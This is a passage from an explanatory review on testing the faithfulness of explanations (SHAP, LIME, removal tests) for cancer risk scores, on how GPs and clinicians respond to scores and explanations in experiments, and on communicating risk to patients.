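Passing the stability test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that gave every patient the same three reasons would also pass. The result also depends on how much the inputs are changed. Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP's contributions stay constant over a range of input values and then jump, so a test with very small changes may miss the jumps.

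Stability also depends on how developers prepare the data. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) compares two identical neural networks trained to detect a dangerous pattern in heart tracings. One received plain tracings, and the other received the same tracings with part of the area under the curve coloured in. Colour made the explanations more stable for all eight explanation methods tested, by up to 0.185 on a scale where 1 means that repeated explanations match perfectly. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, never had a median above 0.010 with either network, so its repeated explanations had almost nothing in common.

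The seed test reruns the explanation program with only its random numbers changed. It matters for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score a random sample of altered records. Sarpong and Commey note that sampling error can break the consistency property that SHAP has in theory. An explanation fails the test if a cited reason changes direction or drops in the ranking between runs, and using more samples usually fixes this.

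A program may also choose its reference patients at random. Smoking contributes most to the patient's score when she is compared with the whole invented general population. If the program drew only ten people from that population, about one run in 40 would include so many smokers that platelets came first. With 100 people, this would almost never happen. If the testers deliberately switch to a different population, the reasons may well change, and the letter fails only if it doesn't name the reference.

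Retraining the model with a new seed is a harder test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can match each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of inputs in order. In simulated data, the order of two equally important inputs flipped about half the time. A diabetes code and a metformin prescription could switch places in the same way in a cancer model. The sensible response is to report the two as a group instead of ranking one above the other.

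### Comparing methods

The testers can also explain the same score with a second method. If the two methods disagree about whether an input raised or lowered the score, or about which inputs mattered most, one of them may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Methods that agree may still share a mistake.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images.

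Agreement varied widely. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some people. For the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the leading words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which parts of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs, a concern for cancer models with thousands of them.

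Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. If the invented model uses age in years, the slope for age is 0.07 log-odds per year, the smallest of the four, so age correctly ranks last by slope. It also correctly ranks third by contribution, because the patient is ten years older than the reference and 10 × 0.07 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 from COPD.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Their main reasons were the theory behind the method or how recent it was (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may be less faithful to the model. Of 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring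 how well each explanation fitted the model.

Testing the model directly is a better way to resolve conflicts between explanation methods, and it is often easy. If one method shows COPD raising the score and another shows it lowering it, the testers can delete the COPD code and rerun the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, which is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks.

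### Randomising the model

The last test is to replace the model's weights with random ones, or shuffle them, and explain the same patients' predictions again. The reasons should change. If they stay much the same, they come from the patient's record or general medical knowledge, and the model has little influence on them.

This test is especially useful for written explanations. Suppose the testers swap two weights in the invented model, so that smoking adds 0.5 and COPD adds 1.6. The patient's log-odds are still −2.3 and the risk is still 9.1%, but COPD is now the leading reason. A language model that receives only the record and the score cannot detect the swap and will probably name smoking both times. One that also receives the new contributions should name COPD first, and if it still names smoking, it isn't using them.

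An explanation that changes when the model's weights are scrambled meets only a minimum requirement. The straight line with the negative risk would pass, because its slopes would change with the weights. The test also requires access to the model's weights, or at least a supplier willing to provide a scrambled copy.

### How retraining changed the reasons in a UK lung cancer study

Lung cancer is rare, so developers often train on a sample with a far higher share of cases than the population. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, tested how this affects explanations. Their data came from British general practices and included 8,412 people with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without, so about 0.6% had the disease. They trained three kinds of model on samples in which the share of cases ranged from 50% down to the original 0.6%, then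 used LIME and SHAP to explain the models' predictions for the same 100 test patients.

The more unevenly the sample was split, the less the top ten reasons resembled those from the evenly split sample. At the natural rate, fewer than 10% of the reasons kept the same rank, for all three models and both methods. In one patient with lung cancer, LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01. The SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and smoking dropped from second to third.

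The 10% figure makes the change look somewhat larger than it was, because a list that loses its first item while everything else moves up one place scores zero, even though nine of the ten reasons are the same. The samples also seem to have been equal in size, in which case the one with the natural rate contained only about 80 people with lung cancer, very few for a model with more than 20 inputs. One of the models trained on it had an erratic curve for age, whereas the evenly split sample gave a steady rise. The shortage of cases may have changed the explanations as much as the imbalance did.

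The results also don't show that LIME or SHAP misdescribed any of the models, because the models were different and a faithful method should have given different reasons for them. The evenly split model can't be used as the standard for judging the others, because its predicted risks are far too high. The highest average risk on its age curve was near 60%, compared with about 1.5% for the model trained at the natural rate.

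A calculation with the invented model shows how much of the difference can come from the scale. In a logistic regression, removing healthy people from the training sample until they make up half of it mainly changes the constant. With a natural cancer rate of 0.6%, this adds about 5.1 to everyone's log-odds and raises the invented patient's predicted risk to 94%. Removing smoking then lowers the risk by 17 percentage points instead of 7.1, although its weight is still 1.6. Developers who train on such a sample have to correct the percentages before they explain them.

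Even so, the study gives hospitals a good reason to explain the same patients before and after retraining a model.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that contributions can't serve every purpose people use them for. It covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the full difference from the reference score, and which treat each input separately when the model only adds up its inputs.

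In an invented model whose only input is the platelet count, a patient's predicted risk is 9.1% and the average is 4.7%, so the platelet count must contribute all 4.4 points of the difference. But the risk curve could be rising, flat or falling at the patient's count, so a contribution of +4.4 points doesn't show whether a slightly higher count would raise the predicted risk.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any contribution and any local behaviour, some model has both. Someone who sees only the contributions therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at inferring whether increasing an input would raise the score, or whether the model is sensitive to that input at all.

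The theorem applies only to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, and to inputs that can take more than a few values. It doesn't cover linear models or yes-or-no inputs such as a COPD code. It is also a worst-case result, so models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images, none of them about patients. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because these questions concern small changes near the person's own record.

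They propose deciding what question needs answering and then testing the model directly. They calculate that for a ten-input model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Many cancer models could score that many records quickly, and the invented clinic's question about smoking needs only one run.

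Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion about decision trees. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model might behave on other records. SHAP values do this for trees with few levels, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Cancer models that add up hundreds of shallow trees probably fall in between, since the sum can be complicated even when each tree is small.

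This supports Rudin's preference for simple models, though explanations of complicated ones can still be useful. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model is near the patient's record, and the stability test provides some of that information.

### When the deciding input gets no credit

The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang criticise SHAP with small examples that anyone can check. One example, in *Explainability is Not a Game*, is a model that predicts how many extra activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from the city, 4 for arts students from outside the city, and 0 for the rest.

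The student has honours status, is from the city and studies science, so the model predicts 1. Only her honours status matters, because changing her home or subject leaves the prediction at 1. Yet when all combinations of inputs are equally common, her SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the city and −0.5 for science.

Honours status gets zero credit because its effects on the average prediction, taken over all the orders in which the features can be learned, add up to zero. With nothing else known, learning that she is an honours student lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1. If her subject is already known to be science, learning the same fact raises the average from 0.5 to 1. If the predictions for arts students without honours were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would get the most credit, even though her own prediction would be the same.

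*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), a preliminary version of the article, examined how common such problems are in all 65,534 models that have four yes-or-no inputs and give more than one answer. It defined an input as irrelevant if it appears in no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. In 62% of the models, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.2%. The share of models is higher because one bad prediction out of 16 is enough to count a model. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) later found some of these problems in practical decision trees too.

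One reply is that SHAP explains the predicted risk, not the decision to offer a scan. In the invented clinic, COPD is irrelevant to the offer in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense, because smoking, platelets and age are enough to put the patient above the 5% threshold. But without the COPD code, the predicted risk would be 5.7% instead of 9.1%. COPD therefore belongs in an explanation of the percentage, though an explanation of the offer could leave it out.

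This reply doesn't work for the honours example, where a reader would naturally take the zero to mean that honours status made no difference. The removal test shows that it did, since the prediction would fall from 1 to 0 if she weren't an honours student but stay at 1 if the city or the subject changed.

The critics of SHAP argue that Shapley values still have a place, and *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores to overcome the flaws. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still gives the use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. Until standard software adopts a better definition, a hospital can use SHAP to find candidate reasons and the removal test to confirm them.

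### A release rule

Dishonest suppliers can manipulate explanations, so the hospital or an independent tester should run the tests. None of the studies above sets a pass mark, but a reasonable starting point is to require a cited reason to keep its direction in all 20 reruns and its place in at least 19.

| Result for this patient | What the clinic releases |
|---|---|
| The reasons beat random sets and hold steady across reruns | The score and the reasons |
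| Two related reasons keep swapping places | The score, with the two reasons as an unranked group |
| A reason is steady but its number isn't | The score and the reason, without the number |
| The leading reason fails the removal test or changes direction | The score alone |
| The tests reveal a fault in the model | Nothing until someone repairs the model |

The explanation should also name the reference and list any missing test results that the model filled in. Statements such as "without the smoking entry, the score would be 2.0%" should come from a run of the model, with a note that the change in score is not the effect of quitting smoking. If a language model writes the text, the values, directions and ranks in it must match the table.

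The clinic should withhold any reason that fails. If a leading reason fails, it should withhold them all, because removing only that one without saying so would make the rest seem more important than they are. It should also withhold them all if the reasons for the test patients barely change after the model is randomised. In both cases, the clinic should still send a well-calibrated score, and the doctor can still see the entries that the model used and check them for mistakes.

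After an update, the hospital should rerun the whole process on the same stored patients and compare the new scores and reasons with the old ones. Updates include retraining, new diagnosis codes, a new method of filling in missing tests, a new reference population, and a new version of the explanation program or the language model. Patients whose score has moved by less than a percentage point but whose leading reason has changed need a closer look, especially if they have already had a letter. Each letter should carry the version numbers, so that a doctor comparing two letters can tell whether the patient or the software has changed.

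## What clinicians do with a risk score and its explanation

A doctor could use the reasons behind a risk score to spot a wrong entry in the record, notice something about the patient that is missing from the model's data, or choose the next test. The doctor could also use them to decide whether to follow the score, or to justify a referral in a letter.

Most experiments test only whether an explanation changes how closely doctors follow a score. Many other studies just ask doctors how much they like or trust the explanation. But a doctor can like an explanation without understanding it, or follow a score more closely without making better decisions.

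### How far GPs follow a cancer score

The most relevant experiments use QCancer, a set of formulas that some British general practitioners (GPs) have in their record software. QCancer estimates the chance that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer now, whereas the invented model estimates the risk over five years. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a 3% risk of having cancer as its threshold for urgent referral.

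Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 GPs written descriptions of 20 fictitious patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated the risk of cancer and rated the likelihood of an urgent referral from 1 to 5. The GP then saw QCancer's estimate, without the algorithm's name or any reasons for the estimate, and could change both answers.

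The GPs changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but they reversed a decision only 3% of the time, about equally often in each direction. The share of decisions that fitted the 3% risk threshold rose from 63% to 68%. This rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the researchers counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer, and about two-thirds of the gain came from uncertain GPs reaching a decision. The researchers also used QCancer's own estimates to decide which patients were above the threshold, so agreeing with QCancer counted as being right. The patients were fictitious, so there were no diagnoses to check the decisions against.

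The GPs were more willing to follow QCancer when it gave a higher risk than they had expected. Their own estimates were higher than QCancer's in 70% of responses and lower in 23%, but the odds that they would change their inclination to refer were nearly three times as high after an underestimate. One GP admitted often ignoring a low score when they already wanted to refer the patient. Even after seeing the scores, the GPs leaned towards referral in 68% of cases, although only 12 of the 20 patients (60%) were above the threshold.

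Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used the same experiment to measure how much the score influenced the GPs' own risk estimates. Their measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

A GP who guesses 3% for the invented patient, sees the score of 9.1% and changes the guess to 6% has given the score a weight of about 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the score, and 1 means adopting it. On average, the GPs gave their own judgement and the algorithm equal weight. In the earliest experiments of this kind, which used non-medical tasks and advice from other people, the weight was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3.

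The score also kept most of its influence when it was far from the GP's own estimate, although experienced GPs in an earlier interview study had said they ignored an algorithm that conflicted with their judgement. Doctors may therefore not use a score the way they say they do. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* likewise found no general distrust of algorithms. Palliative care staff gave more weight to a prognosis when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

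Outside experiments, GPs rarely look at cancer risk scores. Of 157 GPs, only 47 knew of a cancer risk calculator in their practice's software, and 19 of those 47 never used it.

### Whether adding reasons makes a difference

Half of the GPs in the bowel cancer experiment read a short description of the algorithm, covering its accuracy and the 2.5 million patients it was based on. They ended the experiment with a better opinion of the algorithm, but the description had no detectable effect on their decisions. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), 420 US physicians read about a fictitious tool for prescribing and referral decisions. Telling them more about the tool made no significant difference to their confidence or to how useful they thought it was. The physicians answered in 2023 and early 2024, and only about 4% of those invited took part.

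A description of the algorithm is the same for every patient, so it can't show why this patient's risk is high. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, summarise a follow-up experiment in which Pálfi's team explained individual scores to GPs with a chart of each input's relative weight in QCancer's estimate. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice, and Pálfi's team suspected that the GPs had found it hard to understand.

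Rago and colleagues then tested whether other explanations would be easier to understand. Their participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, so the study included few if any practising doctors. They all read about fictitious patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet and saw QCancer's estimates. They compared charts of SHAP values with explanations based on single removal, which show how much the score would fall if one of the patient's entries were replaced with a healthy 40-year-old's. Half saw the single-removal results as a chart and half as text.

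The participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 10:

| Group | SHAP chart | Single-removal chart | Single-removal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| General public | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Both groups felt they understood single removal better than SHAP, and they trusted it more. Rago and colleagues think the text format may account for this preference. The public's ratings support that view, but the students rated the chart and the text almost the same. The researchers didn't make a text version of SHAP because they couldn't find a fair way to put its averages into a simple sentence.

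In a further test of understanding, participants chose one of four descriptions of what the percentage beside each item meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Medical students chose correctly an estimated 24% of the time for SHAP and about 39% for single removal, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Yet 86% of the students could name the most important item, which had the longest bar, for at least three of their four patients.

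The study's example shows how this could mislead a doctor. QCancer gave a 65-year-old heavy smoker with trouble swallowing a 31.9% risk of cancer. The text explanation said that trouble swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%. These percentages add up to 111% because single removal counts combined effects several times. One of the wrong descriptions in the test defined each percentage as the item's share of the predicted risk. A doctor who believed this would conclude that trouble swallowing accounted for nearly all of the 31.9%.

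Clinicians in other studies nevertheless like SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a system that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred the SHAP chart, which they found intuitive. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) also found that SHAP was the favourite among ten hospital specialists. Two of the specialists thought aloud as they worked, and these two spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart. Neither result shows that the clinicians could explain what a SHAP value was.

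Explanations do less well in studies of decisions than in studies of preferences. According to Rago and colleagues, an experiment on prescribing by intensive-care doctors found no benefit from adding reasons to an AI recommendation. The doctors' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study in which 121 participants received an AI system's advice along with either data on its performance, the contribution of each input, or similar examples. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of infections, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because participants who saw the contributions did no better than those who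 saw only performance data.

### Why GPs can accept the same score and disagree about referral

A GP may understand a risk score well and still not follow it. In *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Palfi and colleagues (2025) showed 200 GPs another set of fictitious patients with possible bowel cancer, then asked how the GPs valued the benefits and harms of referral for patients, the health system and society.

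The strongest predictor of referral was how much a GP valued benefits to patients. GPs who thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people were also more inclined to refer. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made GPs slightly less inclined to refer overall, but it did not significantly weaken the influence of these values. The researchers conclude that each GP has an internal threshold for action, which still matters when an algorithm estimates the risk.

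The GPs answered the questions about values after making their decisions, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit them. Still, the result would explain why the GPs in the 2022 experiment so often kept a referral that QCancer didn't support. Two doctors could agree on the invented patient's 9.1% risk and every reason for it, but still disagree about a scan because one worries more about false alarms. Explaining why the clinic chose 5% as its threshold would help more than explaining the score better, which wouldn't settle their disagreement.

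GPs don't think much about the 3% threshold either. NICE's guidelines describe combinations of symptoms and ages without stating a percentage. Of the 94 GPs who wrote comments at the end of the 2022 experiment, only four mentioned the threshold.

### Cancer alerts in real consultations

*Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) is an interview study of 18 GPs who had used cancer alerts with their own patients. The alerts come from tools that search the patient's record for coded symptoms and test results. An alert interrupts the consultation when the patient's risk of any of six cancers reaches 2%. The GP can also open a list of relevant symptoms, add any that are missing and recalculate the risk.

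The GPs valued the alerts as protection against missing a cancer but found many redundant, often because the patient was already waiting for the right test or the GP thought something else explained the symptoms. To dismiss an alert for either reason, a GP has to know which entries triggered it. These dismissals are the best evidence that doctors use the reasons for a score to account for facts the tool doesn't have. However, nobody checked whether the GPs were right to dismiss the alerts, and attributing a symptom to a harmless cause can delay a cancer diagnosis.

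The GPs also expected to pay less attention to the alerts over time. This is a common problem with medical software, and Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode about 90% of alerts. A list of reasons might help a doctor dismiss redundant alerts faster, but it also adds reading to a short appointment.

The interviews suggest that errors in the record are common. One GP called symptom coding "completely unreliable", and another said GPs don't regularly code diarrhoea. GPs tend to code the symptoms they already consider important, so an alert may appear only after the GP has begun to suspect cancer.

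Most of these errors are missing entries, which don't appear in a chart of the largest contributions. If the invented patient had COPD but no doctor had coded it, the chart would show smoking, platelets and age, and nothing would look wrong. A list that included "COPD: not on record" would give the doctor a chance to notice the omission. The alert tools' symptom list makes this kind of correction possible. None of the experiments described here put a wrong entry in a record to see whether an explanation helped doctors find it, although this would be easy to test.

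There is a little more evidence about justifying a referral. Most of the GPs didn't like giving patients a percentage and were more comfortable discussing the symptoms and risk factors behind it. NICE's guidelines also use symptoms and ages, so these reasons should be easier to use in a referral letter than the score alone. A few GPs found the number useful for sharing their thinking or persuading a patient to attend an appointment. These are the GPs' own impressions, and they don't show whether giving reasons in a letter changes what the hospital does.

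The evidence on how explanations affect the choice of the next test is even weaker. Haas and colleagues found that the cardiovascular professionals in their study liked counterfactuals because they seemed to point to an action, but concluded that anyone using them to choose a treatment needs to be careful. None of these studies recorded which tests doctors ordered after reading an explanation of a score. For the invented patient, the argument for repeating the platelet count comes from research on platelets and cancer, and an explanation can only draw the doctor's attention to the result.

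### Whether the tools help patients

The GPs whom Burns and colleagues interviewed were taking part in ERICA, a randomised trial of the alerts in English general practices. The plan was for 265 practices to receive the tools and 265 others to carry on as usual. The main outcome is the share of the six cancers that doctors find at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is likely. The trial will also compare survival, referrals and the number of scans and other investigations.

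The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), gives December 2025 as the intended publication date. It lists no results, but the researchers last edited it in February 2025, so ERICA's results may have been published since.

Earlier studies of similar tools had mixed results. Kostopoulou and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions two of them. In a cohort study, GPs ordered more investigations and diagnosed more cancers after receiving cancer risk tools. In a randomised trial, educational materials for GPs, including one of these tools, had no effect on the time to diagnosis.

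ERICA could show whether the alerts lead to earlier diagnosis, but not whether the explanations do, because practices receive the alert, the percentage and the symptom list together or receive none of them. To measure the effect of explanations, a trial would have to give every practice the same scores but give only some practices the explanations. None of the studies of explanations described here followed real patients to see whether their health improved.

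### Can an explanation help a doctor reject a wrong score?

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped doctors ignore wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD.

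The clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions for six of the patients. The predictions came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received explanations as images.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the changes that Healthcare Dive reports gives these approximate accuracies:

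| Predictions shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, and that improvement wasn't statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations had shown the model was using irrelevant features, so the clinicians could have seen that something was wrong.

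This is the strongest evidence here against relying on explanations to catch a model's mistakes. It may not apply fully to a cancer risk score because, as Cinà and colleagues argued, entries in a record are easier to interpret than marked areas of an X-ray. Doctors could still miss an unsound reason if it looked plausible.

Explanations can make doctors more accurate overall but worse at catching a model's errors. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which heat maps improved radiologists' diagnoses but led them to overrule incorrect outputs less often. Suppose a model gives the right advice about a scan for 90 of every 100 patients. Without explanations, doctors follow 80% of the right advice and overrule 60% of the wrong advice, so they make the right decision for 72 + 6 = 78 patients. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice but overrule only 40% of the wrong advice,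 so they are right for 81 + 4 = 85. But they now follow wrong advice for six patients instead of four, and those six could be the ones with tumours.

Bergomi and colleagues' study is often relevant to this worry, though it was designed to compare explanations. Ten specialists each saw ten real patients with COVID-19, a prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital, and three kinds of explanation. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the specialists knew that some were. The specialists agreed with the prediction in 86 of their 100 judgments, so they must have agreed in at least 36 of the 50 where it was wrong.

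The researchers see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But every specialist saw explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether explanations made them agree with the model more or less often. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of these patients were borderline cases, and the specialists may have had good reasons to prefer the model's answer. The study would have been more informative if the specialists had made their own decisions before seeing the predictions, as the GPs in the QCancer experiments did.

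The three specialists who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of predictions, less often than the others. Specialists with more years of experience tended to agree more often. Neither pattern is reliable with only ten people, but the results give no reason to assume that senior doctors will catch the errors.

### When doctors see the results of following wrong advice

A doctor might still learn to distrust a faulty system by seeing what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

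The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In one, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
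| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians mostly believed the labels, and they also believed that the useless drug worked. Part of the problem is that following the labels made them look correct. With the effective drug, the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Someone who looked only at total recoveries would conclude that the labels were right, but comparing recovery rates among the treated patients in each group would have revealed the mistake.

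The physicians couldn't draw on medical knowledge, because the disease and the drug didn't exist. They also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI system. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on the system could have been reasonable in that situation, and they advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. The study didn't include explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

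Using a cancer risk score could hide its errors in a similar way. If a clinic scans only patients with a predicted risk above 5%, it will find most of its early tumours in that group, and the score will seem to work. Tumours in the other patients may not be found for years, and the doctor who decided against a scan may never hear about them. In the experiment, by contrast, the physicians saw each result immediately. A clinic can't rely on its doctors to notice such errors one patient at a time. It needs to follow up the patients it didn't scan and check the model's calibration among them.

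### When the score is right and the reasons are wrong

All of these tests used a wrong prediction or a wrong label. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the explanations were useful evidence of the biased model's weakness, but the clinicians failed to act on it. A false explanation of a correct score is a different problem, because a doctor could follow the score and still choose the wrong next step.

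The closest example comes from Bergomi and colleagues' study, in which one explanation method builds a small decision tree around each patient. In 2 of the 50 cases, the tree's answer differed from the prediction it was supposed to explain. Two cases are too few to show how doctors react. The specialists also saw a SHAP chart and a second model's explanation alongside each tree, and gave only one answer about whether they agreed with the prediction, so the effect of the tree can't be separated from that of the other explanations.

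An experiment with the invented patient could test this directly. Every doctor would see the same record and 9.1% score. Half, chosen at random, would read that the main reasons were smoking and raised platelets, and the other half would read the false explanation from earlier, that the risk was "mainly due to COPD". The researchers would count how many doctors in each group ordered a scan and how many repeated the platelet count. Asking the doctors how much they trusted the explanation wouldn't be enough, since both versions would probably seem sensible.

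The two groups might refer the patient for a scan equally often, because the score is the same and well above the threshold. The harm would then appear only in the blood tests. An experiment that recorded only the referral, or only how closely the doctors followed the score, would miss it.

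## Telling the patient, and what the law requires

Once the reasons behind a score have passed the tests, a doctor still has to explain them to the patient. A good way to start is to give the risk as a natural frequency, which is a count of people: "Of 100 people like you, about 9 will be diagnosed with lung cancer in the next five years, and about 91 won't." The doctor should also explain who "people like you" are. In the invented example, they are 70-year-olds who smoke, have COPD on record and have a raised platelet count, because the model uses no other information about the patient.

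### Frequencies, pictures and relative risk

Experiments support natural frequencies, but less strongly than their popularity suggests. In the Cochrane review *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011), Akl and colleagues pooled the evidence and found that both health professionals and the public understood natural frequencies better than percentages when working out what a test result meant. But in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (2011), Woloshin and Schwartz gave information about drugs in different formats to 2,944 US adults, who understood percentages slightly better than frequencies.

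The tasks probably explain the difference. Interpreting a test result means combining several numbers, which is easier with counts of people. Understanding a single risk takes no arithmetic, so a doctor can safely give it in both forms, such as "9%, or 9 in 100".

Risks are easier to compare when they are all given out of 100. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated a cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100. For the same reason, a letter that gives the invented patient's risk as "9 in 100" should give the healthy 60-year-old's as "fewer than 1 in 100" rather than "1 in 400", which is more exact but harder to compare.

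An icon array shows the same count as a picture, here a grid of 100 figures with nine coloured in. *The impact of the format of graphical presentation on health-related knowledge and treatment choices* (Hawley and colleagues, 2008) tested six formats on 2,412 people. Tables were best for remembering exact numbers. Icon arrays gave people an adequate grasp of both the numbers and the overall message, particularly people less comfortable with numbers.

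Relative risk is the format most likely to mislead. The Cochrane review found that people understood relative reductions in risk no better than absolute ones, but thought they were larger and found them more persuasive. In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate there were 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year.

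### How certain the 9 in 100 is

Nobody knows whether the invented patient will be one of the nine in 100 who develop lung cancer, and a better model might not change that. The 9% is also an estimate. Suppose the clinic had followed 200 earlier patients with scores near 9%, and 18 of them had developed lung cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6% to 14%. Both ends are above the clinic's 5% threshold, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the offer of a scan. It could affect the offer for a patient with a score of 5.5%, and the doctor should explain to that patient that the decision was close.

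### Radiotherapy and arm swelling

Radiotherapy to the lymph nodes after breast cancer surgery can lead to arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can seriously affect a woman's life. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) tried to make predictions of this risk easier to explain. Their data covered 4,177 women, of whom 259 (6.2%) developed the swelling. The model is a set of neural networks, and a separate program expresses its predictions as 207 if-then rules.

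Each rule is readable on its own, but several can apply to the same woman, and the model has 79 inputs. So the researchers and their clinical partners grouped the inputs into 29 factors, such as smoking, body mass index and the number of lymph nodes removed. Each factor gets a relevance score, which is higher if the factor appears in more of the rules that apply to the woman and if those rules covered more of the women in the data.

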